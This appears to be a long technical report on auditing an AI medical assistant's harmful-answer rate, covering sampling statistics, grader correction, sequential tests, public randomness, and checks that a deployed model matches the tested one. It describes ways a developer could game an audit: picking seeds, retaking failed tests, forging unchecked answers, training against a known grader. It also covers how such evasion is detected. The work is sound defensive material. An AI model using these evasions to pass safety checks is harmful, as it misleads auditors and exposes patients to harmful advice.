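NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Running each of 100 questions 30 times measures benchmark accuracy very well but generalized accuracy poorly, and the medical claim is about generalized accuracy. NIST also fits statistical models that separate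 the variance between questions from the variance within them. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to the same question were less consistent on one set, which consisted of logic puzzles. The statistical models can narrow the uncertainty further, but they require more assumptions about the data. An auditor has reason to prefer methods that assume less when the developer has a stake in the result.

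### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Physicians' time is the main cost, so auditors may use another language model to grade the answers. At low failure rates, the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of an assistant's answers are harmful, the grader would flag 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, of all its answers. An auditor who treated that share as the failure rate would overestimate the true rate almost threefold.

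Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In terms of harmful answers, it reads

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, the true rate. The auditor has to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that physicians and the grader have both marked. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval therefore accounts for sampling error in both the calibration set and the test.

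For the medical claim, the size of the calibration set limits the precision of the estimate. With 500 harmless answers in the set, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone leaves a margin of about ±1.4 percentage points, however many test answers the grader marks. If physicians marked 530 test answers themselves, the margin would be about ±0.85 points. To match that with the grader, the calibration set would need about 1,300 harmless answers (own calculation, normal approximation). The auditor would therefore save physicians' time by having them mark the test answers directly instead of using this grader. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a model grader beats human marking only for some combinations of true rate and grader accuracy.

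The formula also divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. When the detection rate is barely higher, this difference is close to zero and dividing by it magnifies small errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the difference for a grader marking biology questions. It was 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Reusing one model's calibration for the other can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. An auditor should therefore calibrate the grader on answers from the assistant under audit. A developer who knows which grader the auditor uses also has a motive to train the assistant to score well with it, which would invalidate an old calibration.

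For a pass-or-fail decision, the auditor can build the correction into the cut-off. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's failure rate exceeds a set threshold. The test compares the failure rate the grader reports with a critical value that allows for uncertainty in the calibration set, which keeps the chance of a wrong rejection below a chosen level.

### Looking at the results more than once

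In all the plans so far, the auditor fixes the number of runs in advance and looks at the result once. The plans' error rates no longer apply if a developer may retake a failed audit. An assistant with a 3% failure rate passes the 530-run plan 4.3% of the time, but with ten attempts on fresh questions it passes at least once 36% of the time (own calculation). An auditor who checks the count after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks convincing also raises the chance of a wrong verdict, though by less.

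A crude remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks at the data, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. A more efficient remedy is to treat the audit as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that if a game is fair when the null hypothesis is true, large winnings are evidence against that hypothesis.

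Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply this to systems that make decisions about two groups of people. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each pair of decisions, stakes part of it on which group will get the higher score. If the system treats the groups equally on average, no betting strategy makes money on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the bettor's wealth then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every pair and declare the system unfair when it reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of doing so if the system is fair. If the average scores of the two groups differ by Δ, the expected number of pairs needed to reach 20 units grows roughly as 1/Δ².

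Chugg and colleagues compared betting tests with conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating a conventional test on successive batches without correction produced far too many false alarms. Dividing the allowed error rate among the batches mostly fixed this, but the corrected test usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. In one experiment on the census data, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within the error limit, but even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded it.

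The auditor can test the medical claim with a simple betting game. One bettor wagers that the assistant's rate of harmful answers is below 3%. Each harmless answer multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.99/0.97, about 1.02, and each harmful answer divides it by three. At a true rate of exactly 3%, the average multiplier is 0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 1, so the game is fair. At higher rates, the bettor loses on average. A second bettor takes the opposite side, with the multipliers inverted. The auditor accepts the claim if the first bettor's wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the second's does.

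The probability of each error is then at most 5%. The auditor accepts the claim after 147 answers if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 54 answers to that number. The auditor rejects the claim if three of the first 17 answers are failures. Testing an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% takes roughly 300 answers on average, compared with 530 under the fixed plan, though an unlucky sequence can take longer (own calculation, assuming independent questions and seeds). This is a version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

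*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the betting approach to auditors who choose each test based on earlier results, as people do when they look for weaknesses. The error guarantee holds however the auditor chooses the tests and whenever they stop. But the method tests whether a failure mode exists, not how often the public encounters it. An auditor who has searched for harmful answers this way therefore cannot report the share of harmful answers in their tests as the assistant's failure rate.

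### Current guidance

Official guidance now addresses much of this in general terms. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and their intended readers include outside evaluators as well as developers.

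Recommendations aimed more specifically at outside evaluators appeared in July 2026 in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which complements the NIST draft and refers readers to it for more detail. The network brings together nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and the European Union. On statistics, it advises evaluators to

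- run several trials on each test item, to measure how much the answers vary;
- choose the number of items by power analysis, a calculation of how large a sample must be to detect a given difference;
- check a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample;
- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with every result;
- adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and keep a separate set for the final result.

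The guidance also warns that answers can vary because of how a provider batches requests, even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Even if a developer says the assistant runs at that setting, an auditor therefore cannot assume that one run per question is enough.

All of this is sound, but it does not settle how to design a compliance audit. The document sets no minimum sample size or acceptable error rate, and leaves the number of trials to be balanced against the budget. It focuses on what models can do and excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Checking a claim about the rate of harmful answers requires an evaluation of this kind. The document also does not cover adversarial testing or how to interpret results.

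### What a random sample misses

A random sample reflects the questions people ordinarily ask, but someone looking for a harmful answer will not ask ordinary questions. Suppose an odd phrase makes the assistant recommend a dangerous dose every time, and one message in 10 million contains it. The 3,140-run plan has about a 0.03% chance of including such a message (own calculation), so finding the phrase would take a deliberate search. The assistant could comfortably meet the 1% standard and still give the harmful answer to anyone who knew the phrase.

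The result also holds only while the mix of questions stays the same. As the earlier calculation from Xiao and colleagues' data showed, the overall rate can depend heavily on the share of emergencies. An assistant that passes the audit could therefore exceed 1% later if emergencies became more common, even if the assistant itself didn't change. If the auditor reports separate rates for emergencies and other questions, a regulator can recalculate the overall rate when the mix shifts, but the auditor needs enough questions of each kind to estimate both rates.

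Testing can miss very rare failures even when the questions are typical. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These requests were for harmful material, so the figures do not carry over to patients' questions, but they show that a single run can miss many failures.

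Angell and colleagues also measured such rates by importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect those answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives harmful answers a tenth of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, which an outsider with an ordinary account does not have.

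A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the result for another. When Angell and colleagues paraphrased requests without trying to trick the models, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst questions in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each question's probability of producing the bad behaviour and take the ten highest. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest probabilities tend to rise along a straight line as the number of questions grows, so extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a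 factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the single worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

A factor of ten is close enough to warn a developer that a dangerous failure is likely to appear after release. It is too coarse to certify compliance in the running example, where the rate that must pass and the rate that must fail differ by a factor of three. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, assumed that later questions would come from the same source, and did not study attackers who adjust their questions after seeing how the model responds.

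## Securing the random numbers used in the audit

The sample sizes and error rates worked out so far hold only if chance decides which seeds and questions enter the test. A developer who controls the seeds can pass a test of almost any size. An auditor who controls the questions can fail an honest developer or help a favoured one, so the safeguards have to bind both parties. Each use of randomness rests on a different assumption:

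| Use | Assumption | Who could break it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own choices | Independence: each run gets a new seed, unrelated to the question and to the other seeds | A developer who keeps only seeds that give safe answers, or someone who tampers with the generator | A rule, fixed in advance, that computes every seed from a later public value |
| Selection of questions | Representativeness: every message in the population has the same chance of selection | A developer who leaves awkward messages off the list, or an auditor who picks by hand | Outside checks on the list, then a draw based on the public value |
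| Challenges | Unpredictability: the developer cannot guess what the auditor will check | An auditor who leaks the choice or makes it too early | New random numbers after the developer has committed to its answers |

Cryptography helps least with representativeness, because a random draw from an unrepresentative list gives an unrepresentative sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents a protocol for proving that a sample of secret data is random. According to the paper, the protocol shows the quality of the listed items but cannot show that the list is complete. For the medical claim, the auditor could send 50 questions from ordinary accounts during the three months that the claim covers and look for them in the developer's list. If the developer had dropped a tenth of such messages, there would be only a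 0.5% chance that all 50 appeared (own calculation, assuming that the developer cannot recognise the auditor's messages).

An audit can avoid the list by using a public program that generates synthetic questions, but the result then covers only synthetic questions. Couteau and colleagues bound the error in terms of τ, the largest difference between the real and synthetic populations in the probability of any set of questions. The overall failure rates can differ by at most τ, so if τ is 2 percentage points, a synthetic rate of 1% is compatible with a real rate of 3%. For a subgroup that makes up at least a share β of the synthetic questions, the bound grows to 2τ/(β − τ). If emergencies make up 5% of the synthetic questions and τ is 1 percentage point, the bound is 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Someone also has to establish τ separately, which may take a large sample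 of real questions.

### Picking a seed that passes

Suppose an assistant fails 5% of the time on each of 100 test questions, and one master seed determines the random choices in all 100 answers. A randomly chosen master seed gives a clean run with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A developer who may choose the seed can try 1,000 of them, and will find at least one clean run with probability

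1 − (1 − 0.95^100)^1000 ≈ 99.7%

The auditor can then repeat the whole test with the submitted seed and get exactly the answers the developer reported, none of which is forged. If each question has its own seed, the developer needs to rerun only the questions that failed, and about 105 runs in total will produce a record with no failures (own calculation, assuming independent failures).

A developer who chooses the seeds still cannot hide a failure that occurs with every seed. Xiao and colleagues found that chatbots often repeat their errors when asked the same question again, so a real developer would probably gain less from choosing seeds than this example suggests.

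Researchers can inflate their own results in the same way, sometimes without meaning to. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, measured the effect on AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Reporting the best of 10 seeds added 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 added 0.026. The gain shrank as the datasets grew and had almost disappeared at 5,000 examples. A large audit similarly prevents a developer from finding a lucky master seed, because an assistant with a 3% failure rate has so little chance of passing the 3,140-run plan that no feasible search would succeed. But a large audit doesn't prevent cheating when the developer can choose a seed for each question, because the number of extra runs then grows only in proportion to the size of the test.

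A seed chosen because it works on those 100 questions is as likely as any other seed to fail on a new question. This weakens the argument a developer might make that finding a good seed is ordinary engineering and that the public service could use it too.

The same can happen with training seeds, which determine random choices made while building a model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used two test sets to measure how well image classifiers provably withstood small changes to an image. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the correlation between results on the two sets was at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost dataset, it was as low as 31.1%, so the best models on one set were often unremarkable on the other.

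One remedy is to take the choice of seeds away from the developer. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which deals with explanations of automated decisions, recommends seed sets declared in advance or rules that combine the results from several seeds. The developer also has to freeze the model before anyone knows the seeds, because otherwise the developer could adjust the model to suit them.

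### The order of steps

The general recipe in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* is to publish the exact procedure first and then apply it to a random value that appears later. Auditors then cannot bias the selection, and the organisations they audit cannot foresee it. Neither side can plausibly accuse the other of doing so, either. For the medical claim, the steps could be as follows:

1. **Commit.** The developer commits to the model, its hidden instructions, the sampler and the list of eligible questions. The parties publish the evaluation rule, the rule for deriving questions and seeds, and the name and time of the public value they will use.
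2. **Wait.** Nobody can change anything before the public value appears.
3. **Derive the test set.** Both parties put the public value, the commitment and a counter through a hash function. The results determine the 530 questions and the seed for each.
4. **Receive the answers.** The developer runs the committed system on those questions and seeds, and commits to all 530 answers and their marks.
5. **Challenge.** The auditor chooses at random which answers to check, and only now tells the developer.

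The developer can still try 1,000 seeds before the first step, but doing so doesn't help it predict the seeds that the third step will produce. The assistant in the earlier example therefore again has a 0.6% chance of a clean run.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) use the same order in their commit-sample-prove design, described in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then draws the test data, and the developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the standard on those data. They prove that a model that passes is very likely to come close to the standard on new data from the same source. Without this order, a dishonest developer can build a model around known audit data. One such model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data.

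Requiring the developer to commit before the public value appears does not stop it from making many commitments. Each gives a different draw, and the developer can later present the most favourable one without disclosing the rest. Karamuk and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which the developer must reveal 100. A single draw misses all ten bad items with probability 0.35. With five secret attempts, the probability that at least one draw misses them all rises to 0.88.

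The NoCherry protocol makes the developer register its commitment with several independently run servers, under a name that the parties agree in advance. Each server accepts one commitment per name and signs a receipt showing when it arrived. The public value that picks the sample appears a few seconds later. Afterwards the auditor checks the servers directly to see what they hold, so the developer cannot abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault. A selected item that the developer fails to reveal counts as a failure. As long as one of the required servers is honest, the developer can neither backdate a commitment nor pass off a second one under the same name. The drawback is that a genuine fault at a single server also fails the audit. A developer who can invent new names or identities can still try again, so the auditor must insist on one name and one accountable organisation.

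The protocol takes little computation. Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop. Because the protocol disguises each item separately, a developer could reveal the chosen patients' messages to the auditor and keep the others private.

### Lotteries, beacons and joint coin-tossing

Neither party must be able to predict or influence the public value. Couteau and colleagues suggest using a lottery, arguing that anyone able to fix the result would have a more profitable use for that power. The source also needs enough possible outcomes. If a single die roll decided the test set, the developer could prepare for all six outcomes, whereas a lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million (own calculation).

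A public randomness beacon is faster. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy jointly runs one using software called drand. Each organisation's computer holds a share of a secret key and uses it to sign the number of the current round. When enough computers have contributed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into one complete signature, and its hash is the random value. drand's *Overview* explains that no single operator can bias the result. Each round has only one valid signature, so operators who withhold their parts can delay the value but cannot change it. The version that Karamuk and colleagues use publishes a value every three seconds. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, provides documentation for developers.

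Users still have to trust that the operators do not collude. According to drand's *Security model*, anyone who collects more than the threshold number of key shares can compute all future values. A developer working with such a group could learn the test set before committing to its model.

NIST runs its own beacon, which publishes 512 random bits every minute, but users have to trust a single operator. They can reduce that dependence by combining several beacons with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that the combined bits are random as long as one of the sources is. This holds only if no operator can choose its value after seeing the others. In NIST's format, each value therefore commits the beacon to the next one, so the operator cannot adjust it in response to another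 source.

The auditor and developer can also produce a random value without outside help. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone. In an audit, the developer would choose a random number and send the auditor a commitment to it. The auditor would reply with its own random number, the developer would reveal its number, and the two would combine them with exclusive-or. The commitment fixes the developer's number without revealing it, so neither party can choose its number in response to the other's. If either of them chooses at random, the result is random.

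The last step is the weak point because the developer learns the result first. It can run the test privately and refuse to reveal its number if the assistant does badly. The auditor has to treat a refusal as a failure, because starting again would let the developer retake a failed audit. Larger groups have the same problem. According to the notes in *Random Beacons*, a participant in the blockchain Ethereum can influence its shared random value by skipping a turn.

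A coin toss of this kind is quick, but it convinces only the two parties, because outsiders cannot rule out that the parties agreed on the numbers beforehand. A beacon is the better choice for an audit that the public is supposed to trust.

### Why challenges need new random numbers

The developer can safely learn the test questions in the third step, provided the answers really come from the committed model. But a challenge is useless once the developer knows it, as the earlier forged log example showed. If one beacon value determined both the 530 questions and the 50 answers the auditor would check, the developer could work out both lists and forge only the 480 answers that would not be checked. Couteau and colleagues therefore use the public value only to select the test set, and require fresh randomness for the auditor's later challenges.

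A second beacon value can supply the challenge if it appears after the developer has committed to its answers. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking how a company trained a model, for example, selects the stretches of training to recheck by combining the company's committed evidence with a public value that becomes available only after the company commits. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* uses protocols in which the auditor can take its random choices from NIST's beacon, so that anyone who trusts the beacon can check the record.

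Some proofs require the auditor to keep its random choices secret, so a public beacon cannot supply them. In the example of the red and green balls, a prover who had seen the coin toss could answer correctly even if the balls were identical. Waiting for public values can also be slow. An exchange with ten rounds of challenges would take at least half a minute with drand, ten minutes with NIST's beacon and ten weeks with a weekly lottery (own calculation).

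The simplest solution is for the auditor to draw the challenges privately, but then outsiders have to trust the auditor. A verifiable random function can reduce the need for that trust, because only the holder of a secret key can compute its output but anyone can check it afterwards. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such functions in networks where strangers run AI models for one another, to select the checkers and the parts of a computation they inspect. An auditor could publish the matching public key in the first step and later apply the function to the developer's commitment to its answers. This would prevent the developer from foreseeing the selection and the auditor from altering it.

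### Tampered generators

A properly chosen seed gives no protection if the generator that expands it into a long sequence is faulty. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with a widely used generator to see whether anyone would notice. They tested it on a method that repeatedly adds random noise to an image to calculate how much the image can change without changing a classifier's verdict. For some images, the tampering made the result up to 81 times too large. The two versions that were hardest to detect made it up to 18 times and 6 times too large.

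NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators. Three of them reliably detected the tampering when Dahiya and colleagues supplied a million bits. With only 100 bits, the minimum NIST recommends for those three tests, the tests missed the two subtlest versions of the tampering, and detection improved markedly only above 100,000 bits. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a developer's statement that its generator "passed the NIST tests" unless the developer also states how much data it tested.

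Larger samples do not solve the problem entirely. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), which describes the suite, warns that no set of tests can certify a generator for a particular use. *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) goes further and argues that the weakest generators pass the tests easily. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and, in particular, to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. In May 2026 NIST's website still offered the 2010 edition, with a note that a revision was due.

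NIST's SP 800-90 series and Germany's AIS 31 go beyond statistics to cover how a generator works and where its unpredictability comes from. But they were written for cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues want separate standards for machine learning, because AI systems often convert random bits into another distribution and someone can tamper with the conversion. In a chat assistant, the sampler does this conversion, and it could choose the wrong words too often even if it received perfect random numbers.

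An auditor who knows the seed can run a trusted copy of the generator from it and compare the two sequences number by number, which is a much stronger check than any statistical test. Any alteration that affects the audit shows up at the first number that differs. This is another reason to derive the seeds from a public value and to include the generator and sampler in the commitment.

### When pseudorandom numbers are good enough

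Almost all the random numbers in an AI system are pseudorandom, meaning that a fixed calculation produces them from a seed. A generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different sequences, a tiny fraction of all possible sequences of a million bits. In principle, an auditor could tell its output from true randomness by trying every seed, but no computer could finish the search. Cryptographers consider a generator secure when no feasible test can tell its output from true randomness. An auditor who sees only the outputs of a secure generator therefore cannot establish whether they are truly random.

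This makes no difference for the medical claim. Suppose the assistant gave harmful answers 3% of the time with a secure generator but 1% of the time with true random numbers. Counting harmful answers would then be a feasible test to tell the two apart, so the generator would not be secure. The argument is weaker for the fast generators common in AI software. Dahiya and colleagues note that the default generator in PyTorch, a popular toolkit, comes from a cipher that its designers weakened for speed. An accidental link between such a generator and harmful medical advice is unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

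A developer who knew the seed behind the auditor's challenges could predict all of them, even though they would pass all statistical tests. A short seed is nearly as bad, because a developer who saw the first few challenges could try every possible seed and work out the rest. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values (own calculation).

The Dual EC generator is a well-known precedent for hidden knowledge of this kind. Dahiya and colleagues recount that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, pushed for it to become part of an official standard, and that the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. Cryptographers suspected a back door that would let the NSA predict the output, and documents leaked in 2013 revealed an NSA programme for planting such weaknesses.

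True unpredictability also matters when the claim concerns the randomness itself. For example, some methods protect people's data by adding random noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that a developer who selects the seed that gives the best model undermines the privacy guarantee of these methods.

### Seeds in the public service

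These precautions secure only the seeds used in the test. The public receives answers computed from other seeds, so the test result applies to the public service only if that service draws its seeds in the same way.

Suppose the service used a single new seed each day for all users, 1,000 people a day asked the paracetamol question in the same words, and the assistant failed on it 20% of the time. With separate seeds, about 200 people would get a harmful answer every day. With a shared seed, all 1,000 would get one on about one day in five, and nobody would on the other days. The long-run average is the same, but an auditor who tested the service on a single day would test only one seed, however many times they asked the question (own calculation, assuming only the seed varies between answers).

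The auditor can detect careless reuse of seeds by checking a log of the service's seeds. Among 10,000 independent 64-bit seeds, the chance of any repeat is about one in 370 billion (own calculation), so a repeat is strong evidence that the service is not drawing them independently. Deliberate selection is harder to detect, because seeds that a developer has picked because they produce safe answers look as random as any others.

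To prevent such selection, the developer can commit to a secret key before the audit and compute each seed from that key and the request's number, so that each request has exactly one permitted seed. The auditor can later pick requests at random and have the developer prove that it used the right seeds, for instance by disclosing the key once it is no longer in use. The commitment should also state how many answers the service generates for each request. On a question that the assistant fails 3% of the time, a service that generated two answers and always showed the safer one would fail only 0.09% of the time (own calculation, assuming independent seeds). If the developer did this only during the audit, the result would understate how often the assistant fails for the public, even if every seed in the test were properly random. To detect this, the auditor has to rerun real users' requests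 and check that the committed system reproduces the answers they received.

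## Tying the tested system to the deployed one

An auditor who reruns a user's request with the recorded seed will often get a slightly different answer, even if the developer has been honest. The function y = f(x, r) gives the same answer only if the arithmetic is the same, and on a busy service the arithmetic changes from moment to moment. The auditor therefore needs a check that tolerates these differences but still detects the use of a cheaper model, a changed prompt or a replaced answer.

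A service can also depart from its declared system by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that served the open model Kimi K2. On rough measures of how the model used software tools, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version. The paper also cites a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks.

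### Why the same seed can give a different answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers this way for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

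The order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work within a chip. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the best way to divide the work depends on the batch's size. The rounding in one person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason that services give varying answers when nobody has asked for randomness.

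To measure the effect, the company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and needs no random numbers. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ in one token, the model is continuing from different texts, so the rest can differ too.

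The company then replaced the routines that do the sums with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers became identical, but the service slowed down. A smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, up from 26. Batch-invariant routines can still give different results on another type of chip or software version, but an auditor that can use the same chips and software as the developer can demand an exact match for every token.

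Rounding differences can also affect test results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. With greedy decoding, the model's accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of chips and the batch size.

### Checking each token with Token-DiFR

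Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR for cases in which an exact match is too much to ask. It relies on a common way of choosing tokens, Gumbel-max sampling. The model gives every possible next token i a score ℓ_i, its logit. The sampler uses the seed to draw a random number g_i for each token from a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total

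ℓ_i + T × g_i

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. This picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it at that temperature. Anyone who knows the seed can recompute all the g_i, so the only remaining source of honest disagreement is rounding in the logits.

The check has five steps:

1. The developer gives the auditor the request, the seed and the answer.
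2. The auditor feeds the request and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass. This is several times faster than writing a new answer. It also stops an early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison, because the auditor judges each token as a continuation of the developer's own text.
3. The auditor recomputes the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total at each position.
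4. Each token's score is the highest total minus the total for the developer's token. It is zero if the two parties chose the same token. A cap keeps a few extreme scores from dominating.
5. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

Suppose the answer to the paracetamol question begins "You should", and the temperature is 1. In the auditor's copy, "wait" has a logit of 5.00 and a random number of 0.30, for a total of 5.30, while "take" has 3.80 and 1.49, for a total of 5.29. If the developer's answer continues with "take", its score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A word whose total is 2.10 would score 3.20, and rounding is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

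To set the threshold, the auditor runs the declared system on trusted machines, using every combination of chip and software it will accept. These runs show how large the average score can get through rounding alone.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models and report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The rate was about 99% for the two smaller models and 95% to almost 100% for the largest, Qwen3-30B, depending on the chips and software. Even at 98%, a 300-token answer would match in full only about 0.2% of the time (own calculation, assuming independent mismatches). A high matching rate also doesn't prove that the developer is honest. Models with 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 to save money, still matched on 92–93% of tokens. Runs with the wrong seed matched on 76–85%, because one token is often far more likely than all the others.

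The averaged scores separate these cases better. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B, the AUC for detecting 4-bit quantisation was 0.9993, close to the perfect score of 1. The table uses a stricter version of the measure, which considers only thresholds that would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches:

| Deviation in Qwen3-30B | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
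| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit working memory | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Detection in the last row is no better than guessing because the honest runs came from two types of chip, whose results already differed by more than the change in temperature caused. When the auditor's chips and software matched the developer's, the method detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. One honest set-up with different software deviated about as much as the 8-bit memory did. The auditor therefore has to decide which set-ups count as the declared system, and accepting more of them makes a small deviation easier to hide.

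The first row matters most for the medical claim. If a developer reran each harmful answer with new seeds until a safe one appeared, and then reported the original seed, an auditor would probably detect this from a single answer of ordinary length.

Editing one word is harder to detect. Token-DiFR gives the maximum score to any token that the auditor's copy excluded as too unlikely, but it also did this to about four tokens in 10,000 in honest runs of the model Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, about 11% of honest 300-token answers would contain at least one such token, so the auditor could not reject an answer for that reason alone. Checking the whole batch would not help much. If the developer changed one word in 2% of the answers, this would add one suspicious token per 15,000 to the roughly six already expected in an honest batch (own calculation, assuming independent tokens). Checking for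 an exact match on identical chips and software would reveal the edit.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, the sampling code and the seeds. With greedy decoding the auditor doesn't need the seeds, so anyone can check a company that serves an open model. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' results were consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three deviated more. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference, so a high deviation score shows that a system is different but not that it is worse. A dishonest company could also evade the check by running the proper model only for greedy requests.

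A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. But it shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could get staff to write safe answers, run them through the model and hand over valid internal values.

### Comparing only the distribution of answers

An auditor without the model's weights or random seeds can still test whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source and from the public service, then measures how many characters or tokens differ between pairs of answers. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the trusted ones as closely as the trusted ones resemble each other.

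For a closed model, the auditor could collect reference answers on the developer's premises during the audit and compare them months later with answers from ordinary accounts. A developer who recognises those accounts could defeat the comparison.

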